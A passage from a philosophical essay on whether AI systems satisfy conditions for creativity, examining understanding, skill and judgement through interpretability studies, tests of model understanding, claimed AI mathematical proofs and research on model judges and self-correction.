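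Understanding might instead be a set of abilities. The philosopher Alison Hills says that someone who understands why something is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt similarly holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in general terms, without exact calculation. For example, if you know that a gas consists of moving molecules that speed up when heated, you can see without calculating the pressure that heating a sealed tin will raise it, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

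Finally, understanding might be know-how, as when a potter understands clay. She can feel when a pot is about to collapse and can save it, but she may not be able to explain how. The abilities Hills describes are also a kind of know-how, but they are mostly abilities to explain and infer, whereas the potter's are abilities to make things.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder takes a position between these, arguing that chatbots understand some of what they write in the way people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions with the equations but without a deep grasp of why the equations are as they are. De Regt's criterion is stricter, since someone who can only calculate doesn't meet it.

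A model's own statements don't help us choose between these views. The Encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered "yes" when asked whether it understood English words, and later agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contains many examples of people making each claim.

Gaut's argument works only if "understanding" means the same thing in both premises. His evidence that creativity requires understanding is the example of Goodyear, who lacked the abilities to explain and predict that Hills and de Regt describe. Presumably Goodyear also had no conscious grasp of the chemistry, but the example gives no reason to think that consciousness matters. If he could have predicted the effect of every ingredient, we would hardly call his work a blind search, even if he had felt nothing while predicting.

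Searle, by contrast, argues that understanding could be missing however good the answers are. The man in the room can pass out correct explanations in Chinese, and correct conclusions about new cases, and Searle still says he understands nothing. So Gaut supports his first premise with a case about abilities, and his second with an argument that abilities aren't enough for understanding.

Gaut could reply that the abilities presuppose a grasp of meaning. To explain why rubber hardens, you have to be talking about rubber, and a system whose words mean nothing to it can't explain anything, though we may read its output as an explanation. This reply would make the premises consistent, but it needs an argument that creative work requires meaning in Searle's sense. Goodyear's case doesn't provide one, because he knew what "rubber" meant.

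If understanding a domain consists of abilities, experiments can test whether a language model understands it. Researchers would have to check whether the model draws the right conclusions in new cases rather than just reproducing explanations from its training text.

### Skill in place of understanding

Helliwell lists three ways to resist Gaut's argument: drop understanding from the definition of creativity, reject Searle's argument, or keep flair and accept skill in place of understanding. She prefers the last, which fits Gaut's phrase "understanding or skill" and doesn't require settling the dispute over Searle's argument.

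Gaut's four marks of skill apply to a language model that writes sonnets as follows:

| Mark of skill | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Not everyone has it | An untrained network of the same design produces gibberish | Almost every chatbot can now write a sonnet |
| It is an accomplishment | Writing a good sonnet is difficult | The accomplishment may belong to the developers |
| One can practise it | In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and improves as they are scored | Writing sonnets for users doesn't improve a model whose parameters stay fixed |
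| One can learn it | The ability comes from training and not from rules a programmer wrote | Some philosophers deny that machine learning is real learning |

Gaut says that walking is arguably a skill, and nearly everyone can walk, so he can't require skills to be rare. That almost every chatbot can write a sonnet is therefore not a serious objection. A retired pianist who no longer gets better is still skilled, so it also matters little that a finished model has stopped improving.

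It is harder to say whether a model is accomplished. Helliwell suggests that we may hesitate to call a machine accomplished only because we are unwilling to praise it, but adds that it would need some autonomy to be responsible for its work. If accomplishment means deserving credit, we have to decide whether the model is an agent before we can say whether it has skill, so skill can't help us settle the first question. If it means only doing something difficult well, a model that reliably writes good sonnets has it.

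The proposal would fail if skill always required understanding, because Searle's argument would then apply to skill too. Helliwell cites Ian Robertson and Daniel Hutto, who argue that some skills are more like habits and don't depend on knowing facts. She also cites Duncan Pritchard, who thinks understanding is an achievement and typically takes skill. She infers that skill more plausibly comes before understanding. Pritchard's view doesn't establish this, since skill and understanding could each require the other. But the potter's feel for clay makes it believable that some skills need very little explicit understanding.

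Gaut required understanding in order to exclude people who search mechanically, so a skill requirement has to exclude them too. It does in simple cases, such as opening a lock with three dials by trying all 1,000 combinations, which anyone can do without training. It also seems to exclude Deep Blue, because its engineers built in most of what made it play well and it learned little for itself.

But people can become skilled at searching. A thief who practises until he can try a combination every second has learned a difficult and rare skill, though his search is as mechanical as before. To exclude him, we have to require skill at choosing *which* possibilities to try. A language model does well on this requirement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁵⁸ possible texts of 140 tokens, roughly the length of a sonnet. Training has made almost all of them extremely improbable,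 and the model generates one of the rest without working through them all.

A skill requirement works less well for the clerk who knows no English and assembles a sonnet from a manual. After ten years he may be fast and accurate, using an ability that he learned and practised and that few others have. Searle's man in the room also becomes very good at following his rulebook. Both have skill, but neither understands what he is writing. Gaut could still exclude them because their rules leave no room for judgement. But if skill replaces understanding as the requirement, it no longer matters in itself that a poet knows what her poem is about and the clerk does not.

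Helliwell accepts something close to this. She describes the flair that AI systems can have as "non-agential", following Currie and Turner. They find a kind of flair in evolution because it explores possibilities and responds to circumstances, though it understands nothing. On her proposal, language models can therefore meet Gaut's condition for creativity, but meeting it is no longer evidence of agency. To exercise agency in production, a model would also have to understand its domain.

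## Evidence on whether models understand their domains

Researchers can test a language model on new cases, look at the pattern of its mistakes, and examine its calculations in far more detail than anyone can examine a person's.

### Board positions inside an Othello model

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on about 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. The lists did not include the rules, a picture of the board or the colours of the discs. The trained model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

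The model hadn't simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that began with a particular opening move, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. This version still predicted legal moves almost perfectly when a game began that way.

Probes read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers changed the colour of a disc in this internal representation, the model's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game, so the model can't have been recalling a game it had seen. It had learned how the board was arranged from text alone, like the octopus that worked out distances on an island from overheard messages.

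Later studies found that its grasp of the game was patchier than this suggests. In 2024, a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined how the model worked out the board. Othello has one rule for flipping discs, which applies on every square and in every direction, but the model seemed to have learned many separate rules, each covering a few neighbouring squares. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model further to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, its version often allowed the same next moves as the right one, so the model had kept what it needed to choose a legal move but was less reliable about the rest.

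### Sums without a general method

Language models also do some arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several models, including one with 8 billion parameters, solved problems such as 226 − 68. They found single neurons that became active for particular patterns, such as an answer between 150 and 180, and then made answers that fitted the pattern more likely. If a second neuron made answers ending in 8 more likely, and a third did the same for answers between 140 and 165, the three together would pick out 158, though none of them subtracts. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the models did worse on the problems that fitted it.

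A network can also learn a general method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition around a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of all possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the others. After much more training it began to get nearly all the others right. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle and combine the angles with identities such as:

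cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. These angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. The same method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

Researchers call this sudden change "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. When the network starts to generalise, it usually becomes simpler inside, as we would expect if it were replacing a long list of answers with a rule.

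### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding that a model might have. A model with *conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model with *state-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks changes, as the Othello model does with its board. A model with *principled* understanding finds a rule that unifies many facts, as Nanda's network did.

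Their main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature activated for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

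Beckmann and Queloz reject the possible objection that the feature merely goes along with talk of the bridge. They argue that a representation of something has to help cause successful behaviour concerning that thing, and that this feature does. They also answer the objection that a feature, unlike a concept, can't be applied wrongly because it is simply active or not. In their view, training gives a feature a function, so its activity in the wrong place counts as an error.

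These are good reasons to reject the view that models only count which words tend to follow which. But recognising a bridge under many descriptions is a modest achievement, and Gaut's condition concerns something closer to principled understanding. The clearest example of that is a tiny network trained on a single task. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the same model can contain both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. They recommend asking which mechanism performs a given task, rather than whether language models in general understand.

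Narrow rules don't always count against understanding, because people use them too. A shopkeeper adding up a bill may check only the last digit and the rough size of the total. But she also knows what adding is, so she can use a slower method when the shortcut fails. A producer that had only shortcuts would do well on ordinary cases and make strange mistakes on unusual ones.

### Defining a concept and misusing it

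OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it said the words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names such failures after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

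Their argument begins with why exams work for people. A student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which classes each example x as correct or incorrect, and let f* be the right interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation f that a human might have:

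if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The keystone questions for a concept are chosen so that any person who answers them all correctly has understood the concept. A language model could answer them all correctly without understanding it, because a model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. A model has Potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone question right but gets other uses of the concept wrong.

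Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models misused the concepts they had defined correctly. The published misuse rate for classification is easy to misread because it is doubled so that guessing scores 1.

| Task | Example | Published rate | Answers wrong |
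|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap in a poem to make it a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

Requiring the models to classify several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, improved their later performance only modestly.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. They offer examples of mistakes that such people wouldn't make, and the failed rhyme is convincing, but other items are less clear. For the psychological biases, experts decided whether Reddit posts showed a bias such as the sunk cost fallacy, and someone who understands that fallacy might still disagree with them about a particular post. Rhymes and syllables pose a different problem because a model receives tokens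 and never hears the words. Its bad haiku may be due as much to this limitation as to a poor grasp of what a haiku is. Neither problem affects the invented games, which a program could check.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. Two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 2%. But a model can be consistently wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks. No other model failed more.

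In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Some of the answers were deliberately faulty, so that a model couldn't do well by approving everything. The grades were wrong 31% of the time overall and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues double the overall error rate to get 0.62, which they call a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, but their reasoning supports only the original 31%. Even using that figure means counting every slip as a misunderstanding, although people who understand fractions sometimes get them wrong.

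Those models are old, so we can't assume that the models of late 2026 make errors at the same rates. The newer models have used technical definitions correctly in long arguments about questions that no one had been able to answer.

### A new proof about invariant subspaces

If a rule doubles the horizontal coordinate of every point on a plane and triples the vertical one, points on the horizontal axis move but stay on that axis, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*. For decades, mathematicians asked whether every bounded linear operator has one in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where a point can be an endless list of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. An operator is a rule for moving points, and it is bounded if it stretches nothing by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points,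 and it can't be just the zero point or the whole space.

Several mathematicians thought they had proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on a Spanish mathematics blog, recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo claimed the same answer in 2023. On 14 November 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, worked with Claude on the wording and published it in five pages on 2 December.

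Claude built on a recent construction by OpenAI, which it had read on 5 November. The construction settled an easier question, about *hyperinvariant* subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator T if it is invariant under every operator that commutes with T, including T itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. An operator can have invariant subspaces without having hyperinvariant ones. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, OpenAI built its operator from blocks and separated them with projections that commute with T.

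Such a projection is fatal to a counterexample for the harder question. Suppose P is a projection that commutes with T, and x is a point that P leaves where it is, so Px = x. Then:

P(Tx) = T(Px) = Tx

So P also leaves Tx in place. The points that P leaves in place therefore form an invariant subspace, which the counterexample must not have. Claude did not use these projections and instead linked copies of the same block by small perturbations. It obtained the final operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, and showed that assuming an invariant subspace exists leads to a contradiction.

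Computer proof checkers accepted a version of the argument written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) repeated the check with three independent programs and confirmed that the formal statement concerns the right kind of space. When the audit removed the word "closed" from the statement, the proof no longer went through. This was correct, because the theorem is false without that word. For any nonzero point x, the finite sums of multiples of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace that can't fill the whole space, though it may not be closed. A proof that used "closed" as carelessly as GPT-4o used "rhyme" would have failed the check. *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao also read the proof line by line on video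 and accepts it.

### Whether a parrot could have found it

The parrot hypothesis explains some of AI's mathematical successes. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that 14 of the solutions were in earlier papers. A model might have found those 14 in its training text or in a search. To rule this out, the mathematicians behind a challenge called First Proof chose small results whose proofs they had not published. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that they posted their proofs in encrypted form, to be unlocked after a deadline.

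Claude can't have copied its counterexample in this way. Specialists had studied the problem for decades without finding one, and recent papers claimed that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. A model that repeated what it had read would have been more likely to make the same claim.

If "recombining existing pieces" describes Claude's invariant subspace proof, it also describes most of what human mathematicians do, and calling a model a parrot no longer distinguishes it from them. The description better fits an earlier result by Claude on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis places on a single line. Anthropic reports that Claude combined two recent papers with one from 2000 to prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from at least 41.6%. This took two sessions and 31 million tokens of output. (Claude has since proved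 the full hypothesis.) Even there, Claude had to find an inequality that connected the papers. In the invariant subspace proof, it also had to replace the part of OpenAI's construction that couldn't work.

In 2025, Moody reviewed experiments on earlier models and concluded that language models show some parrot-like tendencies but also have a real, though limited, capacity for scientific creativity. The 2026 proofs make it harder to argue that this capacity is limited in mathematics.

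A proof is still imperfect evidence of understanding, because a checker can make up for a model's poor grasp of the subject. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument wrong 27.5% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about once in 15,000 attempts. If a checker rejected each bad step and the model tried again, it would need only about 41 tries on average to complete all 30. But this assumes that the model already has a list of 30 steps to fill in. A checker can establish whether a step follows from the previous ones, but not whether it is worth taking, and replacing commuting projections with coupled blocks is a choice about which step is worth taking.

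Goodyear couldn't extend his discovery because he didn't know why it worked. Claude took a construction made for one purpose and replaced the feature that made it unsuitable for another. If understanding is judged by abilities, this is substantial evidence that Claude understands this part of mathematics. The published proof doesn't record how many other replacements Claude tried first, so the evidence would be stronger if researchers had traced the steps inside the model, as they did for the couplet about the rabbit.

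The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence, although the problem is more famous. Novaknown reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean and that nobody can explain why it works. The invariant subspace proof has 3,753 lines, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step explanation of it. A very long proof could contain a new idea that no one has found, or it could consist mostly of a huge number of cases.

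### Whose understanding the Fields medallists mean

In September 2026, before either proof, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that models could solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

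They mean human understanding. They describe how mathematicians turn a new solution into talks, simpler versions and eventually a textbook, and they fear that AI will break this "human transmission chain". Peter Scholze, who signed the declaration, had been more explicit a few months earlier, when he said that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its residue.

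So the declaration doesn't deny that models understand mathematics. The medallists' complaint would still apply if a model understood its proof perfectly but no person could follow it. People could also learn a great deal from a proof found by a blind search, which involves no understanding.

The medallists write in the declaration that solving a famous problem has been a sure sign of new insight. In the terms of Mancoridis and colleagues, famous problems were keystones for human mathematicians, because nobody could solve one without understanding something new. Whether they are also keystones for models depends on whether a model can solve them by a route that no person could take. A search through millions of cases would be such a route, but a five-page argument that depends on one change to an earlier construction looks much more like the way a person would solve the problem.

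*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on *Proofs and Prompts*, a site about AI and mathematics, contains replies by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. This is a fair point about the community, but it also makes it easier to call something "understood" when nobody grasps it as a whole. Doğan questions the assumption that AI could become extremely good at proving theorems and stay poor at understanding them.

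Tao's account of how mathematicians work suggests a way to test Doğan's point. According to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Tao divides work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it, and only digesting turns the proof into understanding. A model that had digested its own proof should be able to shorten it, explain which step matters most and use the idea elsewhere. The record so far is uneven. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, "so poorly written". Bad writing is weak evidence of bad understanding, and the paper may have been rushed. But explaining a result clearly is one of the abilities that Hills counts as understanding, and a correct proof doesn't demonstrate that ability.

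### Counting, position and physics in pictures

Image generators can make a convincing picture of four clocks when the user asked for three. In 2023, Dhruba Ghosh and colleagues published GenEval, a test that gives a generator short prompts such as "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear" and uses an object detector to check the result. Scores have risen quickly:

| Generator | Right number of objects | Right position |
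|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 39% | 15% |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-4o's image generator (2025) | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 89% | 76% |

These numbers are weaker evidence about counting than they seem, because the prompts ask for no more than four objects. A generator could learn what two, three and four things look like without learning to count, just as people recognise three dots at a glance. Larger numbers are a better test, because anyone who can count to four by a general method can also count to twelve, if more slowly. In 2025, Yuefan Cao and colleagues asked a range of diffusion models for up to 15 objects and found that accuracy fell sharply as the number rose.

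It also matters which part of the system produces the output. A chatbot that passes prompts to a separate image model may answer questions about numbers correctly while the image model draws one more clock than the prompt requested. Newer systems that use a language model to encode the prompt or generate the picture may have improved because they make better use of what the language model has learned.

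Physics is easier to test in videos, where objects fall, roll and spill. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues gave video generators the beginning of filmed experiments and compared their continuations with the real footage. A score of 100% meant that a video matched the recording as closely as a second recording of the same experiment would. The best model scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, scored only 10%. A realistic appearance is therefore poor evidence that a model understands how objects behave.

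Those scores are for generators from 2024, and later ones may do much better. A 2024 study by Bingyi Kang and colleagues gives a clearer idea of what such a system can learn in place of physics. They trained video diffusion models on simple simulated objects, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models predicted motion accurately in situations like those in training and badly in others, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares. Given a red square, the model turned it into a ball as it moved. Apparently it had matched the new object to the training videos by colour and had not learned that a moving object keeps its shape.

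## Judgement and self-monitoring during production

A poet who changes "weeping" to "sobbing", reads the line aloud and changes it back is using both judgement and self-monitoring. *Judgement* is the ability to decide whether and how a rule applies, and to tell better work from worse, where no rule settles the matter. *Self-monitoring* is the ability to evaluate one's work while producing it, and to continue, change or stop accordingly. Someone can have either without the other. An editor may judge a sonnet very well without having written any of it. A bricklayer who checks every row with a spirit level monitors his work closely but needs little judgement, because the level shows whether the row is straight.

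### Where the evaluation happens

Evaluation can affect what an AI system produces during training, in a separate program that checks the output, or in the producer while it works. A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, is an example of evaluation in training. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this kind of image generator in 2014. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and a second, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a picture came from the training set and not from the generator. In a common version, the generator's penalty for a picture is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 2.3 for a picture that gets a probability of 0.1, and about 0.9 for one that gets 0.4. The training program adjusts the generator to reduce the penalty. The discriminator also improves, so the generator has to produce more and more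 convincing pictures.

Helliwell points out that evaluation is central to a GAN's design and counts this as a reason to think it has flair. But developers normally discard the discriminator after training. The generator then turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass. The discriminator's feedback during training still influences the picture, but nothing evaluates it. Reinforcement learning on people's preferences is similar in this respect. A model may write better sonnets because people scored earlier ones, but this doesn't show that it evaluates the sonnet it is writing now.

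FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses an evaluator outside the language model throughout the search. One of its tasks was to find large *cap sets* among the 6,561 points with eight coordinates that are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points in which no three lie on a line, including lines that leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other. As Moody describes, the language model writes short Python programs that should each output a cap set. The evaluator runs them, rejects any with invalid output and records the size of each valid set. The system then gives the model some of the better programs and prompts it to write a new one. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496.

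Gaut's condition, as Paul and Stokes restate it, requires the maker to evaluate the process "as she undergoes it". FunSearch's language model doesn't do this, because it finishes writing each program before the scorer runs it. The scorer can't detect halfway through that a program is going wrong, or that a good idea failed because of a small bug. People also decide when the search has gone on long enough, as the trainer does for the chimpanzee painter. If we count the model, the scorer and the stored programs as a single producer, it would evaluate its work as it went along, but with little judgement, because it only compares sizes.

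Tree of Thoughts, a method Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer to meeting this condition. In one of their tests, GPT-4 had to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which make 24 as (10 − 4) × 4, but starting with 4 × 9 = 36 leaves 10, 13 and 36, which can't make 24. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several continuations and rated how promising each position was, and the surrounding program kept the best. It solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it simply wrote out its steps. The model evaluates unfinished work and its ratings change what happens next, although it does so only when the program prompts it to.

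A producer that uses an outside tool can still be an agent. Poets consult rhyming dictionaries, and the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. A syllable counter can check a line and return "eleven", but the model still has to decide whether to shorten the line or leave it long because the extra syllable suits the sense. Gaut's condition on evaluation concerns that decision.

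### Whether a program can only follow rules

According to an old objection, no program can exercise judgement, because programs only follow rules. At the lowest level this is true of language models. A fixed series of multiplications and additions, together with a random number, determines each token, and the program never has to consider whether to carry out the next multiplication. It seems to be in the same position as the woman with the painting-by-numbers kit.

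Helliwell replies that this confuses two kinds of software. In older AI programs, people wrote explicit rules for the task, but developers train a neural network without giving it a set of rules for responding to each input. She quotes the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who suggests thinking of the network as discovering rules by itself, in a form that is spread across as many as billions of connections and that we may be unable to put into words. Nobody had decided the wording of line nine of the birthday sonnet in advance, whereas the designer of the painting kit had already decided how the picture would look.

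The objection would also rule out human judgement. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a magistrate has to decide whether the ban covers a child's tricycle. Her neurons follow the laws of chemistry exactly, yet she is plainly exercising judgement, so exact rules at one level of description don't preclude judgement at another.

Helliwell's reply removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that trained networks have judgement. She suggests that a network exercises judgement by altering its own parameters, which again places the evaluation in training. She also notes that developers can't predict what such systems will produce, but unpredictability isn't evidence of judgement, since a die is unpredictable too. A network may also learn a rule and then apply it mechanically, like the one that learned to add hours on a clock.

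A better test is what a model does when rules conflict or don't cover the case. The metre of a sonnet calls for an unstressed syllable at the start of each line, but good poets often start with a stressed one, and no rule specifies when they should. Researchers can compare a model's preferences in such cases with those of experienced people, since there is no correct answer to check against.

### Judging stories

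Developers now often use language models to grade writing, including the writing of other models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and a language model rated stories, some written by people and others by language models, on 11 aspects of creativity. The human ratings of the two groups differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher. The model's ratings differed significantly from the human ratings on all 11 aspects and consistently favoured the AI stories. On some aspects, it gave every AI story the same score, even though several different models had written them, and a writer can't use identical scores to choose between drafts.

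One suspected cause is that models prefer text they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with *perplexity*, which is lower for more predictable text. It is 4 if a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. Earlier work found that model judges give low-perplexity text higher scores than people do. If a model judged text only by its predictability, evaluating its own drafts would achieve very little, because it would give high scores to whatever it was already likely to write.

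*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) follows models through successive stages of training. Later training made the models' stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. This is some evidence that a model's taste isn't just a copy of its writing habits. However, when asked which of two stories was more creative, every judge with later training failed a basic competence check that both base models, which had only the first phase of training, had passed. Given scrambled text, some of the judges with later training kept choosing the same answer slot.

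Model judges may also favour writing from their own model family. In *LLM Review* (2026), language models gave one another blind feedback on creative writing. A model judge gave the highest marks to stories by GPT-4o, but those stories did less well on simple statistical measures of novelty, which suggests that the judge may have preferred its own family. Human writers are partial to their own work too, and many put a draft away for a month before rereading it. A model can reread its draft in a new conversation, without the draft's history, but it still has the same parameters.

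### Judging research proposals

Deciding which research is worth doing also takes judgement, and mistakes can waste a lot of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could tell which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored several proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

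This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Baig and colleagues could only just distinguish Fable 5's results from random guessing, and couldn't distinguish the other models' results from it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of LLM agents.

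Fable 5 got 69% right on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it, even though a proposal can answer its question perfectly and still not be worth a year of work.

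Researchers also disagree about proposals. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised it to 68%, before the final selection of clear cases. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. So the test measures quick agreement with experts, which is related to good judgement but distinct from it.

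Models do much better when they can see the results of their choices. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models fixed research problems and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computation for its experiments has twice the expert's "experimental taste". Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. The 24 experts supplied at least two attempts per task, so a person may be able to do much better than the best of them. Even so, Opus 5.5 was using its latest results to decide what to try next, which comes very close to evaluating the process while going through it.

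Choosing a problem is harder for models than designing a study, at least in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found almost the opposite weakness. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Matching other people's choices is a doubtful measure of taste, because a brilliant proposal might match nobody's. But expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from models, gave the worst ratings to the proposals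 whose ideas no human paper shared. The results may differ from Hall and Myers's because political scientists have well-known standards for a good study design, whereas someone proposing a new method has to guess whether it will work.

### From one pass to backtracking

A language model that answers in one pass can't go back and change a word. Moody concludes that continuous evaluation is "inherently missing" from such models, which have to be right the first time. That is slightly too strong, because each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a model that has written a clumsy half-line can still try to make up for it in the rest.

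The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children learn to control their actions partly by talking to themselves. A child tying her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember what comes next and keep her attention on the task, and this speech later becomes silent. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, argues that language models could serve as this inner speech within a larger system. He thinks models with only the first phase of training, such as GPT-3, lack the executive abilities that keep a person's plans and opinions stable. Such a model may alternate indefinitely between two incompatible answers if it is repeatedly told that it is wrong.

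Early attempts to make models check their own work ran into this problem. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to school mathematics problems and correct any mistakes, without telling them whether there were any.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 95.5% |
| After one review | 75.1% | 91.5% |
| After two reviews | 74.7% | 89.0% |

A model can lower its accuracy by reviewing its answers, even if it catches real mistakes. For example, if a model gets 95 of 100 problems right, then corrects two of its five wrong answers but changes six right ones to wrong, it ends up with 91. Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%, because this outside check kept the model from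 changing answers that were already right.

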